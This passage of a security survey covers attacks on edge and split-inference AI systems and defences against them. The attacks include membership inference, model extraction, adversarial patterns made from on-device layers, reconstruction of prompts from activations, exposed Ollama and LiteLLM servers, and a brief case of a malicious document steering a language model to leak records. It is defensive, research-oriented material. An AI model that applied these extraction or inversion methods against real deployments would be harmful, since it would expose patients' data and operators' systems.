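Like the attacks by peers, membership inference through queries exploits the difference in how a model responds to familiar and unfamiliar records. If the model returns probabilities, the attacker can calculate a membership score from a single answer. Isakov and colleagues cite research in which this kind of attack worked through an API without any knowledge of the training data.

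Hiding the probabilities does not prevent membership inference. An attacker who sees only the labels can make 100 slightly altered copies of an X-ray and count how many receive the same label as the original. The label tends to change less often if the model was trained on the original. If it typically stays the same for 97 copies of a training record and 85 copies of a new one, the count helps the attacker tell the two apart.

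This takes a hundred queries per record instead of one. To check 10,000 residents of a city, the attacker would need a million queries. If a central provider allowed 1,000 a day, this would take nearly three years, and the provider could notice the long series of almost identical images. On a captured device that answers 50 queries a second, it would take less than six hours, and the provider would not see the queries.

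### Limits, coarser answers and watermarks

A central provider can count each customer's queries, link accounts that seem to belong to the same person and block those that behave oddly. A separate edge node has a record of only the queries sent to it. If ten hospitals' nodes each allow a caller 1,000 queries a day, a caller who uses all ten can make 10,000. The nodes could keep a shared count, but a node that goes offline would then have to refuse requests or risk exceeding the limit. Giving each node a fixed tenth of the allowance avoids this problem but could leave the busiest hospital with too few queries. A shared limit also requires identifying callers, which is impossible on a server that accepts anonymous requests.

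Some attacks need so few queries that a practical query limit would not stop them. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe GenDroid, which in 2023 got malicious apps past a detector 99 per cent of the time with an average of 77 queries. Older methods needed more than 1,000.

Query limits fail against an attacker who owns the device and can alter its software. The owner can reset the query counter, restore an earlier copy of the device's storage or move the model to another machine. Without a working limit, 10,000 queries at 50 a second take just over three minutes. Even if the software resists tampering, Isakov and colleagues note that someone with access to the circuit board may be able to feed inputs straight to the chip.

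Coarser answers give an attacker less information per query. Suppose the linear model returns only whether its result is above or below zero. The attacker can no longer read off the weights, but can look for the line where the answer changes, which is 3x₁ − 2x₂ + 5 = 0. If the attacker keeps x₂ at zero and the answer changes somewhere between x₁ = −8 and x₁ = 8, each query at the midpoint halves the range. Ten queries locate the crossing to within 0.02, and about ten more locate a second point on the line. The attacker then has a copy that gives almost the same answers, after about 20 queries instead of three. For a large network, the extra queries might discourage a remote caller. A device's owner can make them for free, and may be able to read the exact output from memory before the software rounds it.

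Explanations have the opposite effect because they add information to each answer. A device that highlights which parts of an X-ray influenced its diagnosis may run the model many times to produce one explanation. *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* therefore recommends that researchers state whether they count requests or model runs, and a query limit also needs to specify which it counts.

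A watermark helps the developer prove that a model is stolen. In one common kind, the developer trains the model to give chosen, unusual answers to a secret set of inputs. If there are 100 secret images and ten classes, an unrelated model should give the chosen answer for about 10 by chance, so a suspect model that gives it for 60 is almost certainly a copy. The method works best on stolen files. A student model trained on the attacker's own queries may not learn the unusual answers, because those queries did not include the secret images. *THEMIS* adds watermarks to models already on devices, where the usual methods are harder to apply. No watermark prevents the theft, and the developer can check a suspect model only by querying it, so a thief who uses the copy privately to prepare attacks will probably not be caught.

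Protected hardware is the main defence that still works when the attacker owns the device. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe designs that run the most sensitive layers in an isolated part of the processor and the rest outside it. The attacker cannot copy the hidden layers directly but can still send inputs and record outputs. One attack keeps the exposed layers as they are and trains replacements for the hidden ones, so if 50 million parameters are exposed and one million are hidden, the attacker has to learn only the hidden million.

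### Deceptive inputs made from the first layers

In split inference, an attacker who buys or steals a device gets the first layers of the model but not the layers in the cloud. *Edge-Only Universal Adversarial Attacks in Distributed Learning* (Rossolini, Baldi and colleagues, 2024) tests whether an attacker can fool the whole model using only those first layers. The attack produces a single pattern of small changes that the attacker can add to any image. The attacker sees neither the cloud's outputs nor the full list of classes.

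The researchers used four image classifiers that recognise everyday objects and animals. They split each model a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through its main layers, or just before the final classification step. The pattern could change each pixel value by at most 10 or 16 out of 255.

When any wrong answer will do, the attacker adjusts the pattern so that adding it to an image changes the activations as much as possible. To cause a particular wrong answer, the attacker first trains a small classifier at each accessible layer to distinguish 50 images of the target class from 1,000 others, then adjusts the pattern until these classifiers classify other images as the target. The table gives the range across the four models, with brain coral as the target.

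| Part of the model on the device | Accuracy after the general attack | Images classified as the target after the targeted attack |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 0.6–21.0% | 0.1–4.3% |
| First half | 1.5–10.3% | 1.8–10.3% |
| First three-quarters | 0.8–4.7% | 7.0–44.6% |
| All but the final step | 0.2–2.3% | 67.7–90.2% |

The first quarter was enough to make three of the four models almost useless, but not to control their answers. Patterns from the early layers often pushed many images towards the same wrong class, but not the one the attacker had chosen. Some target classes were also much harder to reach than others.

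An attacker on a central service has no access to any of the layers, but can make a pattern with a different model and hope that it transfers. Patterns made this way left ResNet50, one of the four classifiers, with an accuracy of 9 to 45 per cent, compared with 0.7 per cent for the pattern made from its own first quarter. But for Wide-ResNet101, which has a similar design to ResNet50, a pattern made with ResNet50 worked slightly better than one made with Wide-ResNet101's own first quarter.

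Vision transformers, a newer type of image model, were less affected. With targeted patterns made from the first quarter, a small one was 37 to 48 per cent accurate and a larger one 53 to 57 per cent. With random noise of the same strength, their accuracy was 72 and 76 per cent.

The attack is most useful against devices the attacker does not control, because an attacker who controls the victim's device can simply replace the image or the activations. For example, if ten hospitals use the same first layers, an attacker could use a computer stolen from one to create a pattern that works at the other nine. The attacker would still have to alter those hospitals' X-rays before the model received them, since the experiments added the pattern to digital images. *Exploiting Edge Features for Transferable Adversarial Attacks in Distributed Machine Learning* (2025) considers an attacker who has no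 part of the model and intercepts the activations on their way to the cloud. Encrypting the connection should stop that attack, but not one that uses a stolen device.

Query limits and coarser answers do not help against the edge-only attack, because the attacker never queries the cloud. Rossolini and colleagues tried adversarial training, which includes altered images in the training set. They trained three models on small photographs with patterns that changed each pixel by up to 8 steps, then attacked them with patterns of up to 16. Accuracy was 83 to 85 per cent without an attack. When the pattern was made from the first quarter of the model, accuracy fell to between 18 and 69 per cent, depending on the model and the target. With nearly the whole model on the device, it fell to between 3 and 39 per cent. The defence might do better against weaker patterns, since the attack was twice as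 strong as anything used in training. In their review of on-device AI, Tsiatsikas and colleagues found that about a third of the attack papers concerned adversarial inputs, but none of the defence papers did.

### Recovering a question from the activations

The server in a split model can also be the attacker. Fan and Wang assume the server follows the protocol and knows the layers on the client's device, which is realistic if the server's operator supplied them. In their main tests, the client runs the first five blocks of a language model, each made of several layers.

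The ActInv attack starts with a random input and runs it through its own copy of the client's layers. It compares the result with the activations it received, adjusts the input to bring the two closer, and repeats this up to 2,000 times. Finally, it replaces each part of the input with the nearest token (a word or part of a word). Other researchers have proved that different prompts almost always produce different activations, which is a theoretical reason to expect the attack to work. The proof does not guarantee that a search will find the right prompt, but in practice ActInv usually found it.

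The attack recovered 98 to 99.9 per cent of the tokens from six Qwen3 models and 92 to 99 per cent from four Falcon models when tested on patients' questions to doctors, which averaged 112 tokens. With shorter, general questions and a model of 8 billion parameters, the attack took about seven minutes per question on one desktop graphics card.

A volunteer who hosts some of the layers may not know what the client's layers contain. *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks* tested an attack in which the attacker hosts a block of layers and also runs the ordinary client software. The attacker sends its own text through the client, records the activations that reach its block, and trains a classifier to recognise the token behind each set of activations. This works because the activations at each position depend mainly on the token there and much less on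 earlier tokens, so one wrong guess has little effect on the next.

With unlimited queries, the attack usually recovered more than 90 per cent of the text, even when the attacker's training text came from a different source. With few queries and no training text, another version typically recovered more than half. Earlier layers revealed more than later ones. These figures may not hold for every model. When Fan and Wang ran the classifier attack on their 8-billion-parameter model, it scored only 43 per cent, compared with over 99 per cent for ActInv.

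The attack's success also depends on the type of text. *LLM-Attack Suite* (2026) split GPT-2, an older language model, after its sixth layer and ran the same attack on three collections. The attack recovered all the tokens in a set of clinical notes, 65 per cent of those in computer code and 63 per cent of those in Wikipedia text. The clinical notes came from templates, which made them repetitive and easy to guess, so this result does not show how well the attack would work on real patient records.

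Images are also vulnerable. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe a 2021 attack that recovered recognisable pictures from activations taken after as many as 42 layers. *What Your Features Reveal* (2025) presents an attack that does not need the model's parameters and trains on fewer than 4,096 pairs of images and activations. An attacker who can use the client software could collect these pairs, so keeping the device's layers secret is a weak defence.

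### Hiding the activations

Extraction defences often fail because the attacker owns the device. When the server attacks a split model, the device's owner is the victim and can change the activations before sending them, a protection the server cannot turn off. However, the server needs the same activations to produce a good answer, so changing them can make the answer worse.

Fan and Wang tried adding random noise, removing the activations closest to zero, and their own method, PriPert. PriPert removes the activations whose absence should most mislead a reconstruction. The table shows the results for patients' questions on the smallest Qwen3 model.

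| Defence | Original tokens recovered | Reconstructed tokens that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.5% | 99.8% |
| Noise with a variance of 0.1 | 90.8% | 96.8% |
| Noise with a variance of 1 | 2.7% | 4.1% |
| Smallest 70% of activations removed | 73.3% | 84.3% |
| Smallest 90% removed | 28.9% | 40.8% |
| PriPert, 70% removed | 17.9% | 26.5% |
| PriPert, 90% removed | 4.4% | 8.2% |

The stronger noise stopped the attack but also ruined the model's answers. PriPert protected far better than removing the smallest activations, and Fan and Wang report only a small loss in answer quality. PriPert was less effective on a Falcon model, where the attack still recovered 31 per cent of tokens with 70 per cent of activations removed.

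An average recovery rate can hide the leak of the most sensitive words. A server that recovers 18 per cent of a 112-token question still gets about 20 tokens, one of which could be the name of a disease. Fan and Wang found medical questions easier to reconstruct than general ones, probably because specialist terms have few close neighbours for the attack to confuse them with.

PriPert may also do worse against an attacker who adapts to it. ActInv scores a guess by the angle between the guess's activations and those the client sent. Fan and Wang argue that this already allows for the missing values, but it can favour a wrong question. If the true activations are (3, 4) and the client sends (3, 0), the correct question scores 0.6 out of 1, while a wrong question with activations of (3, 0.5) scores 0.99. An attacker who compared only the remaining values would not be misled in this way, and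 so would be a stronger test of the defence.

Running more layers on the device helps somewhat. With half of the activations removed in the ordinary way, the attack recovered 99.6 per cent of the tokens in patients' questions when the device ran two blocks, and 75.8 per cent when it ran seven. But each extra block gives a small device more work, which split inference is meant to avoid.

*LLM-Attack Suite* tested a fixed random projection, which scrambles the activations by mixing them. With the projection in place, the attack did worse than always guessing the most common token, but the model could hardly learn anything useful. The attacker did not know about the projection, so the test does not show whether an attacker who knew about it could undo it.

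A device can drop some of an image's patches or shuffle them before sending. *Position Matters* (2026) describes shuffling as a way to conceal the patches' arrangement. However, a vision transformer normally adds position information before its first layer, so shuffling the patches after that may not remove it.

None of these methods hides the reply. In Fan and Wang's protocol, the server generates the reply, so it can read all of it. If a doctor asks about a patient's symptoms and the reply discusses treatment for tuberculosis, the server can infer much of the question without reconstructing any of its tokens.

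## Exposed interfaces and software flaws found in deployed systems

The query attacks in the previous section assume an attacker who can already send requests to a model. Scans have found thousands of self-hosted model servers that let anyone on the internet do this without a password. Such a server is exposed, but that does not prove anyone has misused it. A demonstrated flaw is a software mistake that researchers have shown an attacker could use. Observed abuse means somebody has found traces of a real attack. Reported abuse is more limited than exposure, and mostly involves stolen keys, computing power and prompts.

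### How a private model server becomes public

Ollama is a free program for running language models on one's own computer. It loads a model and waits for requests from other programs, such as a chat window. By default, it accepts requests only from the same computer. *Silent Brothers*, a study by the security company SentinelOne and the scanning company Censys, notes that changing one setting opens it to other machines.

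Suppose a hospital installs Ollama on a computer in its radiology department, and doctors on the wards want to use it too. An administrator changes a setting so that the program accepts requests from any network. If the computer has a public internet address, or the hospital's router forwards outside traffic to it, anyone on the internet can now reach the program.

KIberblick's *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (2026) explains that Ollama's local interface requires no login, so a stranger can list the hospital's models, run them, copy them and load new ones. The independent researcher insecurestack adds in *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* that strangers can also delete models or create new ones with their own built-in instructions, and that the owner would not know without checking.

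LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) reports that Ollama's maintainers do not plan to add a login. The developers of Ray, a tool for running AI work across many machines, also left authentication out by default and argued that security was the user's responsibility. In early 2024, researchers discovered that attackers had broken into thousands of Ray servers, according to SC Media. Central services also expose their interfaces to the internet, but their providers normally require a key.

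### Counting exposed servers

A scanner sends a harmless request to many internet addresses and records which ones respond like a model server. According to Tailscale, a company that sells private networking, Cisco's Talos team used Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, and found most of the servers it identified within ten minutes. insecurestack later also searched Shodan, while LeakIX scans continuously with its own tool. The security company Rapid7 also checked each server's list of models for signs of access by outsiders.

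Other scans cover much more than Ollama. Hinton (2026), in *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers*, reports a Censys count of all kinds of AI-related software. Paganini (2026), in *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem*, reports a count by Mysterium VPN researchers of AI endpoints, the addresses at which software accepts requests.

| Team | Date | What it counted | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco Talos | September 2025 | Ollama servers on Shodan | Just over 1,100 |
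| SentinelOne and Censys | 293 days in 2025 | All Ollama hosts seen at any time | 175,108 |
| LeakIX | February 2026 | Ollama servers without authentication | 12,269 |
| insecurestack | April 2026 | Ollama hosts on Shodan | About 25,000 |
| Censys | July 2026 | Servers exposing any AI-related software | 267,915 |
| Mysterium VPN | Reported 11 September 2026 | Exposed AI endpoints | 36,769 |
| Rapid7 | 10 November 2026 | Open Ollama servers | 7,675 |

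The Ollama counts differ mainly because the teams counted different things. SentinelOne and Censys counted every host they saw over 293 days. They saw 36 per cent of these hosts, or about 63,000, only once. A persistent core of about 23,000 hosts accounted for roughly three-quarters of all observations. The size of that core is close to insecurestack's figure for April 2026, and it suggests that Cisco's search found only a small part of the exposed hosts.

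The Censys total cannot be compared with any of the Ollama counts because over two-fifths of the servers it includes run n8n, a program that connects AI models to other software such as databases and messaging apps. Censys found 63 per cent more exposed AI servers in July 2026 than in October 2025. *Companies are building with AI* (Sabin, 2026) and *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds* (Pogorelec, 2026) repeat this percentage from Censys, so they do not confirm it independently.

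### What "no authentication" means

Only 2 per cent of the 36,769 endpoints in Mysterium VPN's count, or about 735, had an HTTP authentication gate, which makes the web server refuse requests that lack a password or key. A program can instead show its front page to everyone and ask for a login before doing anything useful. A test for an HTTP gate alone would count that program as having no gate. The finding therefore does not establish that strangers could use the other 98 per cent.

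In a more direct test, the security company Intruder found servers through the public logs of the certificates that websites need for encrypted connections, then sent "Hello" to the Ollama servers that listed a model. Of more than 5,200 Ollama servers, 1,652 (just under a third) replied without requiring a password. Owners who get a certificate may also be more careful about passwords, so the share could be higher among servers without one.

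*Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025), an academic study of several kinds of software, also found that many public model servers let anyone perform critical operations without authentication. It found that insecure protocols and poorly configured encryption were common too. Even a password-protected server can leak a doctor's question if the question is sent over the internet unencrypted.

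About 80 per cent of the open servers in Cisco's search had no model available to run, although outsiders could still have loaded one.

### What scans miss and overcount

A scan of the public internet cannot detect a model server that is reachable only from inside a hospital, even if every computer in the building can use it without a password. It can also miss servers that use an unusual port, block known scanners or are switched off during the scan. Censys scans every public address in IPv4, the older internet address system, so it would not find a server that has only a newer IPv6 address that way.

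Long scans tend to overcount machines because many home internet connections change address. A computer whose address changed every week for 293 days could appear as about 42 hosts. In the SentinelOne study, 56 per cent of hosts were on fixed-line telecom networks, which include home connections. One machine can also offer several endpoints, so endpoint counts may exceed the number of machines.

Some apparent servers are decoys that researchers set up to watch attackers. Decoys can distort estimates of abuse more than estimates of exposure, because they are built to attract intruders. Rapid7 found signs of outside access on 4,209 of its 7,675 servers, or 54.8 per cent. If 1,000 of those servers were decoys and all of them showed such signs, the share among real servers would be 48 per cent.

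Rapid7 found labels that appeared to come from outsiders on 3,091 servers, and some of these labels contained the server's own address. On 1,817 servers, it found models loaded from a numerical address instead of a named site. Both signs suggest that a stranger changed something on the server, but a label can be less serious because it may mean only that somebody tested whether the server was open.

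### Flaws in the software that runs models

Underhill (2026), in *DEF CON 34*, reported on ten vulnerabilities in llama.cpp, an open-source program that runs language models on ordinary computers. The researchers, who presented the vulnerabilities at the security conference in August 2026, found critical memory-safety flaws, in which a program reads or writes outside the memory set aside for a task. If a program reserves space for 100 numbers but accepts 200 without checking, the extra numbers overwrite whatever is stored next. This may only crash the program, but in serious cases it lets an attacker run code on the machine.

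Later that month, two vulnerability records covered llama.cpp's optional server for spreading a model's work over several machines, which is especially relevant to split inference. In the first flaw, the server did not check data properly. Intruder's *CVE-2026-78147* (2026) reports that an earlier fix for a related problem had added only one of the missing checks, and that the project's website had automatically closed the report for inactivity. In the second, a missing value could disrupt the server. Intruder's *CVE-2026-78148* (2026) notes that the project had not yet accepted a proposed fix.

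A more serious flaw in the same component became public on 26 November, two days after the developers released a corrected version. Faisal (2026), in *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers*, explains that the server skipped a memory check in one unusual case, so anyone who could reach it could crash it or run code without logging in. The flaw scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity. ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-137567* (2026) lists no public attack code, and the flaw was not on the US government's list of flaws that attackers are known to have used.

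Owners do not always have a fix to install. In October, The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) described an unpatched flaw in LMCache, a program used alongside the popular model server vLLM. Unauthenticated attackers could reach the flaw only if the owner had exposed one of LMCache's services to the network. The same software can run in a data centre, so these flaws are not specific to the edge.

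### Attacks on AI gateways

A hospital that uses several models may put a gateway in front of them. The gateway passes each request from the hospital's applications to a suitable model, often one hosted by a central provider. To do this, it stores the hospital's access keys for those providers, which makes it a valuable target.

In August 2026, Microsoft (2026) described break-ins at one gateway and two related systems.

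| Software and its job | Likely way in | What the attackers did |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, a gateway to model providers | A flaw that let users run commands, probably combined with one that weakened the login check | Collected provider keys and database records, secured lasting access and prepared to mine cryptocurrency |
| RAGFlow, which finds documents for a model to use | The exposed application, but the exact flaw is unknown | Set a trap for provider keys entered after the break-in |
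| Kestra, which runs automated workflows | A flaw that bypassed the login | Collected data, looked for secrets in neighbouring programs and mined cryptocurrency |

The LiteLLM attackers went from the gateway to its database, where they copied provider keys and the keys the gateway had issued to its users. An attack on a hospital's local gateway could therefore give an intruder access to the hospital's accounts with central providers. The attackers also looked for and removed other people's mining software, so they evidently expected rivals to find the same machines.

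These three investigations document real abuse but are too few to show how common it is. Microsoft was highly confident that the attackers got in through exposed interfaces. It had little confidence about which flaw let them run code in RAGFlow, so the owner of a similar system cannot be sure that a particular update would have prevented the attack.

Strangers can get into some gateways without exploiting a software flaw. *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways* (The Hacker News, 2026) reported that the security company Wiz had found 294 of 3,074 exposed gateways accepting the example administrator key. In October, *Warning Over High-Risk Vulnerabilities in Widely Used LLM Gateway Tool* (Palmer, 2026) reported two more high-risk flaws in LiteLLM. An update can fix a flaw in the code, but owners who have kept the example key still have to change it.

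### Borrowed computers and stolen prompts

Attackers have also used exposed models to run their own tasks. On 12 June 2026, the security company Sysdig saw an attacker use an open Ollama server to make decisions for an automated hacking tool, according to VPNCentral's *Hackers abuse exposed Ollama servers to power autonomous hacking tools*. The tool could identify software on other systems, look for known flaws and attempt to break in. The server's owner paid for the computing, and no central provider could notice or refuse the requests. SC Media mentions another campaign against exposed models, which the company Pillar Security named Operation Bizarre Bazaar.

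Nearly half of the hosts in the SentinelOne study advertised that their models could use tools, for example to run code or call other software. SentinelOne considers such hosts the most serious risk when they also lack authentication, because a stranger's request could make the model act on other systems. If the model can search a hospital's documents, a stranger might obtain their contents by asking. The study did not record how many strangers had used these capabilities.

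Miller's *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (2026) describes how the security researcher HD Moore tested companies that host AI models for others. He sent them prompts containing fake secrets and waited for somebody to use one, which would show that the prompts had been breached or misused. OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to many providers, then dropped three of them and stopped treating 125 endpoints as eligible for its promise that providers keep no data (The Hacker News, *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft*, 2026).

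These providers received the prompts, so an attacker inside their systems would not need the reconstruction attacks that researchers have tested on split inference. Miller reports that one of the three was apparently Phala, which uses only protected hardware. Such hardware offers attestation, a signed certificate of which code is running, which a customer can check before sending a prompt. But the certificate only identifies the code, so the check will still succeed if the approved code has a flaw.

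### Websites that can run a browser's model

TrendAI's *The Browser Is Now an AI Runtime* describes another interface that many owners may not know they have. Google's Chrome browser installs a 4.27-gigabyte AI model on suitable desktop computers without asking the user. Any website visited over an encrypted connection can then run the model. Chrome does not ask for consent, show that the model is in use or limit the number of requests.

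A website can do this without breaking into the computer, because the browser allows it. TrendAI's finding is therefore evidence of exposure but does not establish that any site has abused the access. A dishonest site could, for example, have its visitors' computers write spam. If 10,000 visitors each kept a page open for ten minutes, the site would get almost 1,700 hours of free computing that a central provider would charge for.

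Access through a website gives an attacker little extra help with model extraction or membership inference, because anyone can install Chrome and query the model on their own computer. The privacy risk would be greater if a browser trained its model further on each user's writing, because a website could then test the model for traces of that writing.

### Patching one service or thousands of nodes

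A central provider can fix a flaw on its own machines without waiting for its customers to act, but until it does, all its customers may be at risk at once. With independently run nodes, developers have to release a fix, and then every owner has to hear about it and install it. If each of ten hospitals independently has a 90 per cent chance of installing a fix within a week, the chance that all ten do so is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. If the hospitals train a model together, an attacker could use a single unpatched hospital to take part in the training.

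Censys could read the version number on 89 per cent of the exposed n8n servers. Of those, 76 per cent, or about 77,000 servers, ran a version with at least one critical flaw made public since December 2025, although some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit on a particular server. Pogorelec reports that use of the oldest versions in the Censys data barely declined, so some owners may never update.

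Nobody can switch off all the exposed Ollama servers at once. SentinelOne could not classify the network type of 19 per cent of the hosts it studied, and it warns that security teams often cannot identify who is responsible for a server. Nearly half of the hosts had a model in the same compressed format, so a flaw in how software handles that format could affect tens of thousands of them, and each would need its own update.

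Some edge systems keep a central point of control. OpenRouter could stop sending requests to three providers without repairing anything on their machines. Google can install a large model on Chrome users' computers without asking, and could presumably deliver a security fix just as easily. Central control makes patching faster, but an attacker who took over the update channel could reach the same computers.

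### Whether anyone has used the laboratory attacks

None of these incidents involved membership inference or a synchronisation attack on an edge AI system. In the break-ins that Microsoft investigated, the attackers wanted credentials, lasting access and computing power, which are easier to sell or use than the knowledge that a particular patient's X-ray was in a training set.

Both attacks would also be hard to notice. An exposed server may keep no record of the queries, a hospital that studies its neighbours' models leaves no trace on their machines, and a delayed update can look like a poor connection. So the lack of reports is only weak evidence that nobody has tried these attacks.

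The scans also mainly covered systems where such attacks have little purpose. The most common models on the Ollama hosts were Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2, which companies train centrally and release publicly. An attacker can download the same models, so testing one on someone else's server reveals nothing more. A model that a hospital had fine-tuned on its own patients' data would be a better target. Ollama servers also take no part in training rounds. Federations of hospitals or phones would be a better place to look for both kinds of attack, but a scan for open model servers would miss most of these federations.

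### Passwords, private networks and updates

Requiring a password or key would stop a stranger from using an open Ollama server. It protects less well against software flaws, since attackers probably bypassed the login in Kestra and may have done so in LiteLLM. It also fails if the owner leaves an example key in place. Microsoft recommends giving each team its own key with a spending limit, so that a stolen key does less damage.

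Keeping the server off the public internet protects against more of these attacks, including those on flaws that nobody has discovered yet. insecurestack recommends restoring Ollama's original setting or using a private network. If outside access is necessary, an authenticated proxy can check each caller before passing on a request. Ten hospitals that train together must be able to reach one another, but each can accept connections only from the other nine. An intruder who breaks into one of the ten would still be inside the private network. A firewall also would not stop a website from using Chrome's model, because the page runs in a browser already behind the firewall.

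Limiting outgoing connections can help after a break-in. The LiteLLM attackers' program tried three ways to send out the stolen keys. All three might have failed if the gateway had been able to contact only its approved model providers. A gateway needs few outside connections, so the restriction should cause little disruption.

Servers that must accept outside requests still need updates, but updates do not undo a successful attack. The LiteLLM attackers added their own login key to the machine, and the RAGFlow attackers changed the files that start the program. After such an attack, the owner has to remove what the attackers left behind and replace every key they could have read.

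## What surveys and official guidance recommend

Official guidance on edge AI concentrates on the device, including which software it runs, which model it loads and what happens if somebody steals it. Researchers who study on-device models have also focused mostly on theft, at least when designing defences.

### What a systematic review counted

In May 2026, Tsiatsikas and colleagues compared research on attacks with research on defences for models that run on phones and other devices. They searched the Scopus database of academic publications separately for attacks and defences, and found 260 different records. They rejected 170 after reading the titles and abstracts and another 29 after reading the full text, which left 61 papers with experimental results, 17 on attacks and 44 on defences. The review's introduction gives the total as 71, probably because that figure includes ten earlier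 surveys.

| Subject | Attack papers | Defence papers |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of the model (intellectual property) | 4 (24%) | 27 (61%) |
| Deceptive inputs (adversarial attacks) | 6 (35%) | 0 |
| Data privacy, including membership inference | 2 (12%) | 10 (23%) |
| Tampering with the model or its results | 2 (12%) | 3 (7%) |
| Physical attacks | 2 (12%) | 3 (7%) |
| Draining the battery or overloading the device | 1 (6%) | 0 |

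The abstract says that half of the defence papers concern intellectual property and the conclusion says about two-thirds, but the count gives 61 per cent. The defence papers in the table add up to 43, so one is missing.

The researchers list no defences against deceptive inputs, partly because of how they searched for and sorted papers. Their defence search included terms such as "trusted execution" and "model protection", which favour work on theft, but not "robustness" or "adversarial training". Both searches also required a phrase such as "on-device inference", so they would miss a general defence that also works on phones. The researchers then sorted papers by their main technique, so they did not list FakeNN as a defence against deceptive inputs, even though they describe it as protecting against both deceptive inputs and theft.

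Counting papers shows what researchers study, not how often attacks happen or how much harm they do. The study of more than 200,000 Android apps counts the same as a test on one chip. With only 17 attack papers, adding or removing one changes a category's share by about 6 percentage points. The review was also meant to exclude training across several devices, so its counts are weak evidence about attacks on federated or decentralised learning.

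### Government and industry guidance

In guidance in effect since 15 July 2026, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security advises organisations that build or run edge AI to list every device that uses AI, work out what would happen if each one failed, and protect the most critical first. It says they should sign models and configuration files, check the signatures before loading the files, and encrypt the files so that a copy will not work on another device. They should also watch for sudden changes in how often a model runs or what it outputs. The Centre adds that AI-controlled machinery needs a shut-off that works without the AI.

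Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments*, published in September 2026, covers models on hardware that the customer runs. A cloud provider can check its own machines, but here the customer has to do the checking. Microsoft recommends attestation to verify that the computer is running approved software, and provenance, a record of where and how each file was built, to verify that the model files came from a trusted source. Both are necessary because an attacker can poison the model without compromising the computer, or vice versa.

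Microsoft also recommends placing a program with fixed rules between a model and anything the model can control. If a malicious document causes a hospital's language model to try to send out patient records, this program can block the request. Neither the Canadian nor the Microsoft guidance includes tests of how well its measures work.

### One model update, from signing to loading

Suppose a vendor sends version 8 of its pneumonia model to a hospital computer that runs version 7. The update depends on secure boot, which checks the computer's software each time it starts. Code fixed in the chip checks the signature on the first program, that program checks the operating system, and so on up to the program that loads models. If a signature is wrong, the computer stops, because otherwise an attacker could replace the program that makes all the later checks.

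The vendor calculates a fingerprint of the new model file, which would change if anyone altered even one parameter. It puts the fingerprint, the version number and the type of device into a short document called a manifest, and signs the manifest with a private key. The hospital's computer can check the signature with the matching public key but cannot create a signature. *RFC 9124* (Moran, Tschofenig and Birkholz) describes the information that a manifest for small devices must contain.

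| Check on the hospital's computer | Tampering it stops | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Signature on the manifest | An update from someone without the vendor's key | An update signed with a stolen key |
| Device type | A genuine update meant for other equipment | A harmful update for the right equipment |
| Version number | A return from version 7 to version 6 | An outdated version newer than the installed one |
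| Fingerprint of the downloaded file | Changes made on the way to the hospital | A backdoor that was there before signing |
| Attestation before the vendor releases the decryption key | Loading the model on a computer with altered software | Software changes after the check |
| Fingerprint again at loading | Changes to the stored file | Changes to the X-ray before the model receives it |

A simple checksum cannot replace a digital signature. *TinyML Security* (Huckelberry, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes an update system for very small devices that relies on checksums alone. Checksums catch transmission errors, but an attacker can send a different model with its own correct checksum.

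Signing only the model is not enough either. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe an attack that changed how apps prepared images for their models and worked on 82 per cent of 320 apps. It left the model files unchanged, so checking their fingerprints would not have detected it. Another attack added backdoors to the models in 54 of 116 Android apps. Checking the fingerprint when a model loads should detect that change, unless the attacker has also replaced the program that does the checking.

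The Update Framework's *Security* page recommends requiring several signatures on an update to protect against a stolen signing key. If an update needs signatures from three out of five keys, a thief with two keys cannot produce a valid update. The vendor also needs a quick way to replace stolen keys.

The version check can fail on a device that has been offline for a long time. An early draft of the manifest standard by Moran describes how an attacker can offer such a device an old update with a valid signature. If the device runs version 4 and the latest is version 8, it will accept version 6, even if version 6 has a known flaw. An expiry date on the manifest would prevent this, but only if the device knows the current date. An attacker who could set the device's clock back could make the expired manifest look current.

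### Attestation and what it leaves unproved

Before releasing the key that decrypts the model, the vendor's server sends the hospital's computer a new random number. A protected part of the computer takes a fingerprint of the installed software and signs the fingerprint and the random number together, using a private key that ordinary software cannot read. The server releases the decryption key only if the signature is valid and the fingerprint is on its approved list. The random number stops an attacker who has changed the software from reusing an answer the computer gave before the change.

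Attestation identifies the installed software but does not prove what that software later computes. Microsoft therefore treats access to a model or key as a lease, which the computer must renew by passing attestation again. *AttestLLM* (2025) describes protected hardware that periodically checks a few layers of an on-device language model for a watermark and resets the device if the watermark is missing.

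Checking only some layers saves time but can miss a change. If an attacker altered one of 32 layers and each check covered two randomly chosen layers, 20 checks would have about a 72 per cent chance of finding the change.

### Protected hardware

On a small device, the isolated part of the processor may have too little memory for the whole model. *VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, 2026) tested a way around this on a microcontroller, a small, cheap chip that runs a single device. The chip had 64 kilobytes of protected memory, but the image classifier took up 76.

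Kiri and colleagues encrypted the classifier's last three layers. A small protected program decrypts these layers into ordinary memory and blocks other software from reading them. This added 0.83 milliseconds to an inference that takes 1.16 seconds. A signed proof that the right model produced the result took another 230 milliseconds, which would make each inference about 20 per cent longer. They leave the signature out of their overhead figure because the system they compared theirs with would also need one.

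The protected program also counts queries and, if the model's owner has set a limit, stops on reaching it. In the tests, it rejected a repeated request and a request over the limit. Someone who controls the device's ordinary software would not be able to reset the counter. But the owner still has to choose a limit low enough to prevent copying and high enough for normal use. The chip also does not respond to interrupts, signals that need immediate handling, for more than a second during each inference, which might be too long for a factory controller.

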